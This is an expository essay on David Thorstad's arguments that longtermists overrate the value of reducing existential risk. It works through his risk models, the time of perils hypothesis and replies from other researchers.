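# David Thorstad's critiques of longtermism: astronomical value, the time of perils and the scope of longtermism

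## What longtermists claim and what Thorstad disputes

Longtermism is a view in moral philosophy about how much weight to give the distant future in present decisions. Its strong form holds that in many situations the most important feature of an action is its effect on people who will live centuries, or millions of years, from now. The view developed alongside effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with limited money and time, and it has drawn charitable money away from global health and poverty relief towards preventing human extinction. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that longtermists overrate both the value of reducing extinction risk and the range of decisions their view applies to.

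### From two wars to a global priority

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of all living people with one that kills everyone. Thorstad retells the comparison at the start of *High risk, low reward* (2023), the paper that contains most of his case about extinction. The second war kills only another 1% of the population, yet Parfit judged it many times worse. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, even if it took them centuries. The second war would prevent all later generations from existing, so their science, music and whatever else they would have cared about would be lost too.

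Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made this kind of loss a subject of study. He defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count, even though people lived through it. (Thorstad treats every existential catastrophe as extinction in his models, and he thinks that dropping this simplification would not make reducing the risk look more important.) As Thorstad reads them, Bostrom and Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), took from Parfit the practical lesson that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than work on poverty, global health or racial injustice.

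Parfit's comparison does not establish that by itself. It concerns the size of a loss, but no available policy is certain to prevent extinction. A donor can only make extinction slightly less likely. To value a change in probability, longtermists use expected value, the sum of an action's possible values, each weighted by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300 = £3.

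They then value the human future in the same way. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, and that ten billion people live in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so survival to the end would mean 10¹⁷ lives. A 0.1% chance of that gives 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, expected future people, more than 10,000 for each person alive today. Greaves and colleagues intend this figure to be cautious, since it leaves out settlement of other solar systems.

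With a number that large, even tiny changes in probability look worth paying for. In 2007 the researcher Jason Matheny estimated that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. One two-millionth of 100 trillion is 50 million lives, at $400 each. For artificial intelligence, Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants would cut the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 0.001%. A £10,000 donation would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, while the best short-term charities for people save about four lives with that sum. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the 0.001% is an assumption, and so is the 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years. Thorstad disagrees with longtermists mostly about numbers of this kind and the models that produce them.

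The case also needs the moral premise that a benefit or harm matters equally whenever it happens. The contrary attitude, which economists call pure time preference, is to prefer that good things come earlier simply because they are earlier. Greaves and colleagues ask the reader to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred. If nothing else differs, it seems clear that one should save the two.

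Longtermism also requires that people be able to influence the far future deliberately. Greaves and colleagues concede that the long-run value of many actions is hard to predict, but they answer that some states of the world persist once they come about. They compare this to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls back and forth until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such state, so an action that makes it less likely has a foreseeable effect on the far future, even if nobody can foresee what people will do if they survive.

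### What is best and what we ought to do

Longtermists differ in how much they claim. The weaker claim, which Thorstad takes from MacAskill, is that securing a good long-term future is one of the important moral priorities of the present. Thorstad has fewer objections to this. He argues against the stronger claim that securing that future is by far the most important thing to work on now.

Greaves and MacAskill gave the standard statement of the stronger view in a 2021 paper. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Philosophers call this claim axiological because it is about which options are best. Thorstad uses an earlier, more general formulation that is not limited to the most important decisions. In this formulation, axiological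 strong longtermism (ASL) is the claim that the best option in a decision is among those whose expected effects on the very long-run future are near-best. One can then ask whether ASL is true of a given decision, large or small.

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad reads "expected" in this claim ex ante, which means judging an option by the evidence available when the choice is made, not by what later happens. Many trivial acts may have changed the course of history, but that gives nobody a reason to choose one over another beforehand.

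None of this establishes what anyone ought to do, since many people think an act can have the best effects without being obligatory. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond and fetch her football. Wading in might do more good than staying dry, but it does not seem obligatory, whereas it plainly is if the child is drowning. They infer that we are morally required to take the action with the best effects when those effects are much better than those of the alternatives and any extra personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They say longtermist projects resemble rescuing the drowning child because they do many times more good than the best short-term projects.

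So the duty depends on the size of the advantage. If reducing existential risk is only somewhat better than preventing malaria, the case looks more like the football example. Thorstad addresses only the claims about value, not theories of obligation, but he notes that duties to promote long-term value would weaken as that value shrinks.

### High risk and astronomical value

Many people who want more work on existential risk also think the risk is alarmingly high. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and compares it to Russian roulette. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees put the chance that civilisation collapses by then at 50%. These estimates are of different events, since civilisation can collapse without humans going extinct, and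 people who attend a conference on catastrophes are not a random sample of experts. Ord attributes only one chance in ten thousand over the next century to natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and one in a thousand to climate change. Engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with ours account for much of the rest.

Thorstad calls the view that existential risk is very high "existential risk pessimism". For his calculations, he sets the risk at 20% per century. He separates this view from the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best things anyone can now do to reduce existential risk have astronomical value. He names no threshold for "astronomical". When the word confused a reader of his blog post *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad explained that it means the value is very large. This vagueness is only a limited problem, since longtermists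 need a value large enough to greatly outweigh the good the same money could do for people now, and readers can check his results against that.

Thorstad argues that the two claims conflict because, across a range of models, a higher level of risk lowers the value of reducing it or leaves that value unchanged. This is surprising, since people usually have more reason to guard against likely dangers than unlikely ones. Greaves and colleagues, for example, allowed humanity a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years, but at a steady 20% risk per century, the chance of lasting even a hundred centuries is about one in five billion. Anyone who accepts both the 0.1% chance and a 20% risk this century has to believe that the risk will fall a long way, and fairly soon. Many pessimists do believe this, and Thorstad calls their belief the time of perils hypothesis.

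Thorstad himself argues, in a long series on his blog *Reflective Altruism*, that effective altruists exaggerate existential risks, including those from climate change and engineered pathogens. He adopts the 20% figure from his opponents to see what follows from it. This argument doesn't apply to longtermists who think the risk is low, and on Thorstad's own models they have a stronger case for reducing it than those who think it is high.

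### Thorstad and his papers

Thorstad came to the subject in July 2020, when he joined the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre then directed by Hilary Greaves, as a postdoctoral fellow. He had finished a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard that May. He moved to Vanderbilt in August 2023, according to his curriculum vitae. He also works on bounded rationality, the study of how people should reason and decide when they have limited time, information and computing power. He has continued to work with people he criticises. He edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, and the book includes Greaves and MacAskill's own case for strong longtermism.

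Thorstad's critique of longtermism rests mainly on two lines of argument, though his paper titles can suggest more. In March 2022 he circulated a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, which became *High risk, low reward*, published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023. The two titles refer to the same argument. Thorstad did not originate its basic model. In *Blog update* (2024) he credits Ord with a substantial fraction of the models and thanks Tom Adamczewski, who, he says, "wrongly refuses credit" for advancing them. Thorstad uses the models to dispute the usual reading of high estimates of existential risk, the best known of which is Ord's.

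Thorstad's other line of argument is older. He released the first version of *The scope of longtermism* as a working paper in June 2021, and the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* later accepted it. Its archive record lists it as forthcoming. Thorstad asks how often people face decisions in which the best option is best because of its long-term effects, and answers that such decisions are rarer than longtermists suppose. This argument does not depend on existential risk being high. The two lines are still connected, because if reducing existential risk were ten or twenty orders of magnitude better than anything else, almost any choice with the faintest influence on that risk would fall under longtermism. A lower value for risk reduction therefore also helps to keep longtermism's scope narrow.

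Thorstad is assembling this work into a book, *Beyond Longtermism*. He was writing it in December 2024 and had not finished it when he recorded an interview for the podcast *Into AI Safety* in October 2025. Vanderbilt University's notice of a workshop on the manuscript describes it as the first scholarly monograph to examine longtermism systematically against short- and medium-term alternatives. In the interview, Thorstad said that he distrusts objections that claim to have found longtermism's one fatal flaw, because a single premise that could defeat longtermism would have to make a very strong claim. He prefers to combine many modest objections that most readers can accept, and then make a positive case for an alternative.

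### What he grants

That preference explains why Thorstad concedes so much at the outset. In *High risk, low reward* he accepts expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, which ranks options by their probability-weighted value, and consequentialist evaluation, which judges actions by their outcomes. He lets his opponents use totalism, the view in population ethics that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so that extra happy lives add value. He also does not discount welfare for being in the future. Much of this is close to what he believes. He recalls that when he arrived in Oxford, many people thought these views led almost inevitably to longtermism, and he set out to show that someone who likes them can remain unconvinced.

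Other critics reject some of longtermism's moral assumptions. Harry Lloyd, for example, defends a degree of pure time preference. A longtermist who finds that preference indefensible, as many philosophers do, can reject his objection on that ground. Another objection comes from population ethics. On a person-affecting view, which values making people's lives good but not making more good lives, extinction may not be so terrible. Greaves and colleagues answer that people who hold such a view should still be strong longtermists, because they can work on how well future people live, for instance by influencing the values of powerful AI systems or limiting climate change. Neither reply answers Thorstad's argument about extinction. To resist it, a longtermist has to dispute the model or defend a forecast about how risk will change.

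These concessions also limit Thorstad's argument. Expected value reasoning gives full weight to small chances of enormous gains, so he cannot dismiss a long and populous future merely because it is improbable. He has to show that the probability multiplied by the gain is modest. His risk models concern survival, so they do not cover efforts to improve a future that will happen anyway. He suggests that doubt about how long the future will last should plausibly lower the value of those efforts too, but he leaves the details to later research.

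In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad allows that some projects to reduce existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and that further spending could turn out to be "quite valuable". He has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. Riley Harris's summary of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute states its conclusion with about the right strength: existential risk may be worth working on, as one of several competing global priorities.

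## Why high risk can lower the value of reducing it

Thorstad argues for this conclusion with a model from Toby Ord and Tom Adamczewski that is simple enough to work through by hand. He changes its assumptions one at a time to see whether any change would restore the astronomical value of reducing existential risk.

### The Simple Model

Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in each century. Nothing of value happens after extinction, and a century counts only if humanity reaches the end of it. This century then contributes v(1−r) to the expected value of the world, the next contributes v(1−r)², and so on without end. Each term is smaller than the last by the same factor, so the sum is finite:

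v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is 4v, or the value of four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is 999v.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1−f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1−r)/r for everything afterwards, or v/r in total. The value of the cut is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r.

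Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is thus worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. In the more dangerous world, the cut adds ten percentage points to the chance of surviving this century instead of one. But survivors there face the same 20% risk in every later century, so their expected future is worth only a tenth as much as in the safer world. Even eliminating this century's risk adds only one century of human life in expectation.

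A century of human life is still worth a great deal, but the Simple Model greatly reduces the estimated value of donating to AI safety. Greaves and colleagues valued a £10,000 donation at 10,000 lives. With 20% risk and ten billion people per century, it is worth five on the Simple Model, only about one more than the best short-term charities would save with the same money. Such grants remain a reasonable use of money, but they lose almost all of their advantage over those charities.

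The pessimist's case for reducing risk is weaker still if we compare equal percentage-point reductions instead of equal fractions. That may be a better comparison, since halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 2% risk. Lowering risk from r to r−f is worth fv/r, which falls as r rises. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% and only 0.005v when it is 20%.

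Both formulas hold the size of the risk reduction fixed and leave out its cost. If risk is high because people have neglected obvious dangers, a given sum might buy a larger reduction than it would in a safer world. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that tractability could complicate his argument in this way. He has shown that high risk can lower the value of a given reduction, but not necessarily the value of a given donation.

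### If later centuries are worth more

The assumption that every century has the same value is hard to defend, since later centuries could have more people living longer and better lives. Cutting this century's risk raises the chance of reaching every century by the same proportion, so the cut is worth the value of the world multiplied by fr/(1−r), however value is distributed over time. If growth makes the future more valuable, the value of the cut rises in proportion.

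*High risk, low reward* considers several growth paths. If the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk is worth fv/r. If it is worth N² times as much, the result is fv(2−r)/r², and with N³ it is fv(r²−6r+6)/r³. A 10% relative cut then has these values:

| Value of later centuries | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
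| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | 73,505v | 7.5×10⁷v |

Growth raises the value of the cut at every level of risk, but far more when risk is low. Under linear growth, the cut is worth a hundred times as much at 0.2% risk per century as at 20%, and under cubic growth more than a million times as much. Growth puts most of the value in distant centuries, and a world with 20% risk per century has only about an 11% chance of lasting even ten centuries.

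The rationale for cubic growth is that if humanity spread through space in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it occupied would grow with the cube of time. Thorstad thinks it is generous to assume that the value of centuries grows this fast, because people would have to start expanding soon and keep expanding aggressively for a very long time. At 20% risk per century, expansion that begins in fifty centuries has almost no expected value today, because humanity is so unlikely to survive until then.

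Exponential growth is more of a problem for Thorstad's argument. If value grows by a fixed percentage each century, total expected value becomes infinite once growth is fast enough to offset the risk. At 20% risk per century, the threshold is growth of 25% per century, or only about 0.22% a year. Thorstad replies that nobody expects exponential growth to continue forever. World income per person is about $12,000 a year, and if it grew at 2.1% annually it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. He adds that welfare does not rise in proportion to wealth, since a person whose income is multiplied by a million is not a million times better off. These are good reasons to reject endless exponential growth, but because the threshold is so low, his result depends on growth eventually slowing.

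### Cutting risk in every century

The action considered so far reduces risk in only one century. An institution might reduce risk for longer, but on the Simple Model even removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth only Nv. Cutting risk by the fraction f in every century, forever, would be worth (f/(1−f))(v/r). If risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. The value grows without limit as f approaches 100%, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would eliminate existential risk forever.

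Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists sometimes assume such enormous and lasting cuts without saying so. Bostrom imagined a billion more years on Earth, containing 10¹⁶ lives, and calculated that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. The multiplication is right if he means cumulative risk, which is the chance of at least one catastrophe over a long period. If each of N centuries carries a risk r, cumulative risk equals 1−(1−r)^N. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years at constant risk, the risk per century has to be about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad prints 1.6). This is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20%, and people alive now have little control over most of the centuries involved. Bostrom's figure would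 be correct if later centuries were already safe, because a small cut in this century's risk would then reduce cumulative risk by nearly the same amount.

Thorstad gives an example from biosecurity. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% would cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved, on their most favourable figures. They left out every other existential risk. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50, and if the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, it rises to $250. He puts the best global health programmes at about $100. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower estimates of biological risk, the cost is above $35,000.

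### A short time of perils

High risk and astronomical value can both be true if the risk will soon fall. Suppose it stays at r for N centuries and then drops permanently to r_l. A world that has reached safety is worth V_SAFE = v(1−r_l)/r_l, which is the Simple Model with the lower risk put in. Humanity gets that far with probability (1−r)^N. Adding the value of the dangerous centuries, the world today is worth:

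v((1−r)/r)[1−(1−r)^N] + (1−r)^N V_SAFE

Multiplying by fr/(1−r), as before, gives the value of cutting this century's risk by f:

fv[1−(1−r)^N] + fr(1−r)^(N−1) V_SAFE

The first term is the value gained during the dangerous centuries by cutting risk, and it is always less than v. Any astronomical value must come from the second term, which is the value of a safe future multiplied by the extra chance of reaching it.

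Take a 20% risk for two centuries, followed by 0.1% per century, and a 10% cut in this century's risk. V_SAFE is then 0.999/0.001 = 999 times v. The dangerous centuries contribute 0.1 × (1−0.64) = 0.036v, and the safe future contributes 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v = 15.98v. The total is 16v, compared with 0.1v on the Simple Model. The table in the penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward* has the same figure, but the draft's running text says 160 centuries, as does Thorstad's 2022 working paper. That number belongs to a later risk of 0.01%, as the full set of results makes clear:

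| Risk after the dangerous period | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16.0v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160.0v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts twenty centuries instead of two, the 16v shrinks to 0.4v, because humanity has only a 1.2% chance of getting through. Thorstad illustrates this with two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense for her to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The other faces it for a year, so he will almost certainly die whatever he does and would do better to enjoy the days he has.

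Under the same formula, higher risk can make reducing it more valuable if the dangerous period is short. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth 16v when the present risk is 20%, but only about 2v when it is 2%. For cuts of a given fraction, higher risk increases the safe-future part of the formula until r reaches 1/N, where N is the number of dangerous centuries. At 20%, the usual intuition that bigger dangers are more worth reducing is therefore right for any period shorter than five centuries. For cuts measured in percentage points, higher risk still lowers the value slightly: a one-point cut is worth 8.0v at 20% and 9.8v at 2%. Thorstad's claim that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk therefore mostly fails when the danger is brief, though it holds when the danger persists.

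Many pessimists would say that they always expected the high risk to be brief. Ord's one-in-six estimate covers roughly the next hundred years, not every century to come. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to do the most good, describes a similar view as fairly common among people worried about AI. On this view, risk is high now but will fall very low if people develop AI that shares human goals. Thorstad has accepted the complaint about his wording. He said he had tried defining pessimism as a claim about this century alone, but then had to keep repeating the assumption of constant risk, which readers also disliked. He also suggested reading his result as a reason for pessimists to believe in a time of perils. On that reading, the models show how soon and how far the risk must fall, but do not refute Ord.

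### If growth is fast and then levels off

Other critics have more strongly challenged Thorstad's assumptions about the value of later centuries. They argue that a civilisation using a sizeable share of the sun's energy might produce a billion times as much value per century as ours. It might also reach that level quickly and then stop growing as it ran out of new resources, and none of Thorstad's growth formulas describes this pattern.

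Thorstad agreed that constant value is a bad assumption, and said he had included growth to test it. He calculated that even if value grew with the fifth power of time, a 10% cut at 20% risk would be worth about 24,000v, and that someone more optimistic about risk could get the same value with much slower growth. But he had not considered growth that levels off, and invited the critic to model it. He also doubts that later centuries will be so populous. In *Three mistakes*, he cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. He allows that digital minds designed to multiply could be an exception.

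Muñoz Morán supplied the missing case in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for Rethink Priorities. He rebuilt the model in years and combined several paths for risk with several paths for value, including logistic growth, which is rapid at first and then flattens out. The risk paths included constant risk, a time of perils, two dangerous periods with a safer one between them, and a risk that decays gradually. The figures below are for an action that cuts risk by one part in ten thousand for five years, and their unit is one year of human life as it is today. The constant risk is equivalent to 20% per century.

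| Path of risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decay | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |

A second dangerous period lowers the value of reducing risk by only about a fifth, so longtermists don't have to assume that the coming crisis is the last. If risk instead declines gradually, at least at the rate Muñoz Morán chose, the value is hardly higher than under constant risk.

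The figure of 180 years is the most awkward one for Thorstad. It assumes a permanent 20% risk per century and no time of perils, yet a tiny, short-lived cut in risk is worth nearly two centuries of present human life. This is because the assumed growth is so steep that the average future year, weighted by the chance of reaching it, is worth about 360,000 times as much as the present one. At 20% risk humanity can expect to complete only four more centuries, so nearly all of that growth has to happen soon. The result is a real exception to the claim that growth alone cannot make risk reduction very valuable when risk is high, but it depends on a forecast at least as bold as the time of perils. Muñoz Morán himself warns against changing one's mind much because of particular numbers, since there are so few data to fit such models to.

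### Discounting and the demands of morality

Economists often discount future benefits by several percent a year, and they usually justify this partly by uncertainty about whether anyone will receive them. A constant extinction risk produces this kind of discount. At 20% per century the rate is only about 0.22% a year, but it reduces the weight of the tenth century from now to 11%. Thorstad therefore suggests in *High risk, low reward* that some opponents of longtermism don't need to assume pure time preference. But the discount accumulates only while the risk stays high. After a two-century time of perils, the weight on the future is still 64%, and it barely falls after that.

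The models also bear on an old complaint that consequentialism asks too much of people, traditionally because it would require the well-off to give away much of what they own to help the poor. Longtermism seems to make the problem worse, because it could require them to spend that money on future generations instead, while neglecting poverty and racial injustice in their own time. Some people would consider this wrong, not just more than duty requires. Thorstad replies that if risk is high and stays high, both preventing extinction and saving for later generations become less valuable, since those generations will probably never exist. Consequentialists may then do more good by helping people alive today, in which case they still face the original complaint but not the stronger one. This reply doesn't help those who expect a short time of perils, or those who think risk is low and so have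 reason to save for a future that will probably arrive.

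## Will existential risk soon fall?

Pessimists need risk to fall two-hundredfold to get from 20% per century to 0.1%, and two-thousandfold to get to 0.01%. Thorstad sees some reason to expect risk to rise instead, because pessimists attribute today's high risk to technologies of unprecedented destructive power, and later inventions will probably be more powerful still. In *High risk, low reward*, he examines three arguments that risk will fall anyway and finds all of them inconclusive.

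### Growing wiser

The astronomer Carl Sagan, often credited with the idea of a time of perils, thought that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom and that we would be in danger until wisdom caught up. Bostrom suggested, more tentatively, that an optimist could expect prejudice to recede and people to get used to thinking about global risks. Ord compares humanity to a young person who hasn't yet acquired "civilizational virtues" such as patience, prudence and unity. Groups can have traits that their members lack, so humanity might become more patient even if the average person doesn't.

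Thorstad complains that this gives little detail, and tries to add some by working through two of the virtues. A government that cares only about its own citizens undervalues protection against a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and a united humanity would correct this. But he says many nations already contain at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting them would make the group each government cares about at most twenty times larger, and so make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to them.

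This estimate is less reliable than it seems. Only China and India have more than 5% of the world's people. The United States has about 4%, which gives a factor of about 24, and for Britain the factor is over a hundred. Thorstad also counts only the people who would benefit from safety, but rivalry between states creates danger too, because governments build nuclear arsenals out of fear of each other. A united humanity would lose that motive, and nobody knows how far risk would then fall. Still, Ord would need a reason to expect unity soon, and Thorstad is right that Ord doesn't give one.

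As for patience, some countries have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations. Thorstad accepts that such reforms have helped with climate policy, but he doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

### Buying safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), offers an economic argument, which Thorstad considers among the best available. Aschenbrenner divides the economy into one sector that produces consumption goods, C, and another that produces safety, H. Existential risk at any time is

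δC^ε H^(−β)

where δ is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. If ε and β are both 1, doubling both outputs leaves risk unchanged, while doubling consumption and quadrupling safety halves it. With consumption held fixed, bringing risk down from 20% to 0.1% per century would take more than 200 times as much safety.

Aschenbrenner argues that a rich society would choose that much safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so the best policy is to move more and more workers and researchers into safety. Risk may rise for centuries, but it then falls exponentially towards zero. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution. But the result depends on the model's constants. Aschenbrenner warns that catastrophe may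 be impossible to avoid if consumption raises risk strongly enough and the returns to research shrink quickly.

Thorstad's main objection is to treating consumption as the source of existential risk. Consumption drives climate change, but pessimists worry mostly about AI and engineered pathogens, which become more dangerous as technology advances. The proofs may not hold if technology replaces consumption in the equation, since technology is an input to both sectors. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, some pessimists oppose developing ways to deflect asteroids because people could use the same methods to steer one towards Earth.

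He also doubts that societies will allocate resources optimally. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer to let others pay for it, and politicians facing an election have little reason to spend on the distant future. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's paper, made the related point that fear of being conquered can push countries into dangerous spending no matter how rich they are.

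Aschenbrenner has since reworked the model with the economist Philip Trammell in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They cite Thorstad's complaint that people rarely defend the time of perils, and make risk depend directly on the level of technology and on policy. They define cumulative risk, X, as the sum of the risks at every moment from now on. The probability of surviving forever is then e^(−X), which is above zero if X is finite. They find that even when every advance makes the world more dangerous, a planner who chooses the best policy may tighten safety quickly enough for risk to rise and then fall. The planner need not care much about the distant future.

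This answers Thorstad's objection about consumption, but not the one about optimal policy. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own examples, policy follows a fixed schedule, and risk equals the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks as 1/(1+t)². If technology grows as (1+t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1+t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That bears on whether to slow technology down, but a pessimist also needs to know how far risk will fall and when, and proving that a Kuznets curve can exist doesn't establish when.

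### Settling other worlds

Sagan also thought that every civilisation that survives has to spread into space, and Elon Musk gives the same reason for wanting to settle Mars. A supervolcano or an asteroid is very unlikely to destroy two planets at once. But on Ord's figures, eliminating every natural risk would lower total existential risk for the next century only from 16.67% to 16.66%. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists could stop an AI able to take over the Earth, or that terrorists who could infect everyone on Earth would be unable to get a pathogen to Mars. He allows that distance might protect people scattered across many star systems, but thinks settlement on that scale is many millennia away.

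Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that most settlements could be vulnerable without all of them being vulnerable. Some groups would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, and might cut off communication to keep out hostile AI. War would also be less likely because settlements would have little to do with each other, like Bolivia and Bhutan. If there were enough settlements, only a few would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. A commenter on Rendall's post answered that an AI doesn't need anyone to receive its messages because it could send a probe, and spacecraft already reach Pluto in about ten years.

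Even if Rendall is right about isolation, the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how soon isolation comes. Suppose settlement eventually cut risk to one in a million per century. If that took ten centuries at 20% risk per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 2,700v. If it took fifty, the same cut would be worth less than half of v, because humanity would almost certainly die out first.

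### AI as a way out

Thorstad's paper doesn't address the argument that matters most to many of his opponents, which is that advanced AI might end the time of perils. It might do so, for example, by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, as Bostrom suggested in 2014. Thorstad acknowledges this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside as too complicated for one paper. Many people estimate present risk as high because of AI, and some of them expect AI to remove the other risks if it doesn't kill us.

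In a second post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall (2024) distinguishes risks that recur from risks that come with a transition. Humanity risks nuclear war in every century that it keeps nuclear weapons, but it may face the risk of building superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) only once. If such AI is impossible, or if we build it and survive, that danger may be over. Applying the same 20% to every later century would then count one danger many times.

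This alone doesn't make later centuries safe enough. Suppose that 15 of this century's 20 percentage points of risk come from a one-time AI transition, and the other 5 from dangers that recur every century. Later risk is then 5% per century, and a 10% cut in this century's total risk is worth only 0.4v. The AI also has to suppress the remaining dangers permanently. Rendall thinks a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors might manage this, and gives a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure our long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he called the figure his subjective judgement, though he was fairly confident that 0.5% was too low.

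In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, because he thinks it assumes scientifically implausible rates of growth.

Even if Thorstad is wrong about the pace of AI progress, fast progress would not by itself show that later risk will be very low. It would bring the dangerous transition sooner, but safety afterwards would depend on what the resulting systems aim at, who controls them and whether the arrangement lasts. Slow progress wouldn't rule out a short time of perils either, since two centuries is a long time in the history of computing.

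### Past survival and unknown rates

Some of Thorstad's readers argue instead from the past. If humanity had faced a 20% risk in each of the roughly 3,000 centuries since our species appeared, we would almost certainly not exist. Risk was therefore low for most of that time, and anyone who thinks it is high now already believes that it has changed greatly once. These readers see no reason why a second change, back to low risk, should be so much harder to believe than high risk that continues indefinitely. They compare it to recovery from a serious infection, after which a survivor's risk of dying usually returns to about what it was before.

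The comparison makes a return to low risk somewhat plausible, but risk was low in the past partly because the dangerous technologies didn't exist, and nobody expects people to forget how to make them. Returning to the old level also would not produce the largest estimates. If risk fell after two centuries to the one in ten thousand that Ord attributes to nature, a 10% cut now would be worth 160v. For that figure to reach the thousands, humanity would have to become much safer than Ord thinks it would be with natural risks alone.

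Long-run forecasts are also doubtful because nobody knows the rate of risk. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which gives humanity less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. Rendall points out that someone who finds both estimates equally credible should end up much closer to Ng's view of the distant future. A rate ten times lower gives a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, so averaging the two chances of survival gives about 18%. Averaging the two rates first would give only 0.4%.

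On the Simple Model, uncertainty about the rate of risk makes less difference than one might expect, since a 10% cut is worth 0.1v whatever the constant rate is. Uncertainty matters much more if later centuries are worth more than this one, or if present risk is high and we don't know how far it will fall. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, commenting on Rendall's post, prefers Christian Tarsney's work on longtermism to Thorstad's because Tarsney considers a range of possible rates for extinction risk in the far future instead of relying on one.

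### How small a probability is enough?

Yetter-Chappell turns this into a general objection. In his 2022 working paper, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that pessimism about existential risk may count against the view that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Yetter-Chappell replies in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that a hypothesis can be probably false and still dominate an expected value calculation. Even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough, unless an equally credible scenario with the values reversed cancels it out. He therefore thinks that critics can defeat the argument only by showing that the favourable scenario is vanishingly unlikely.

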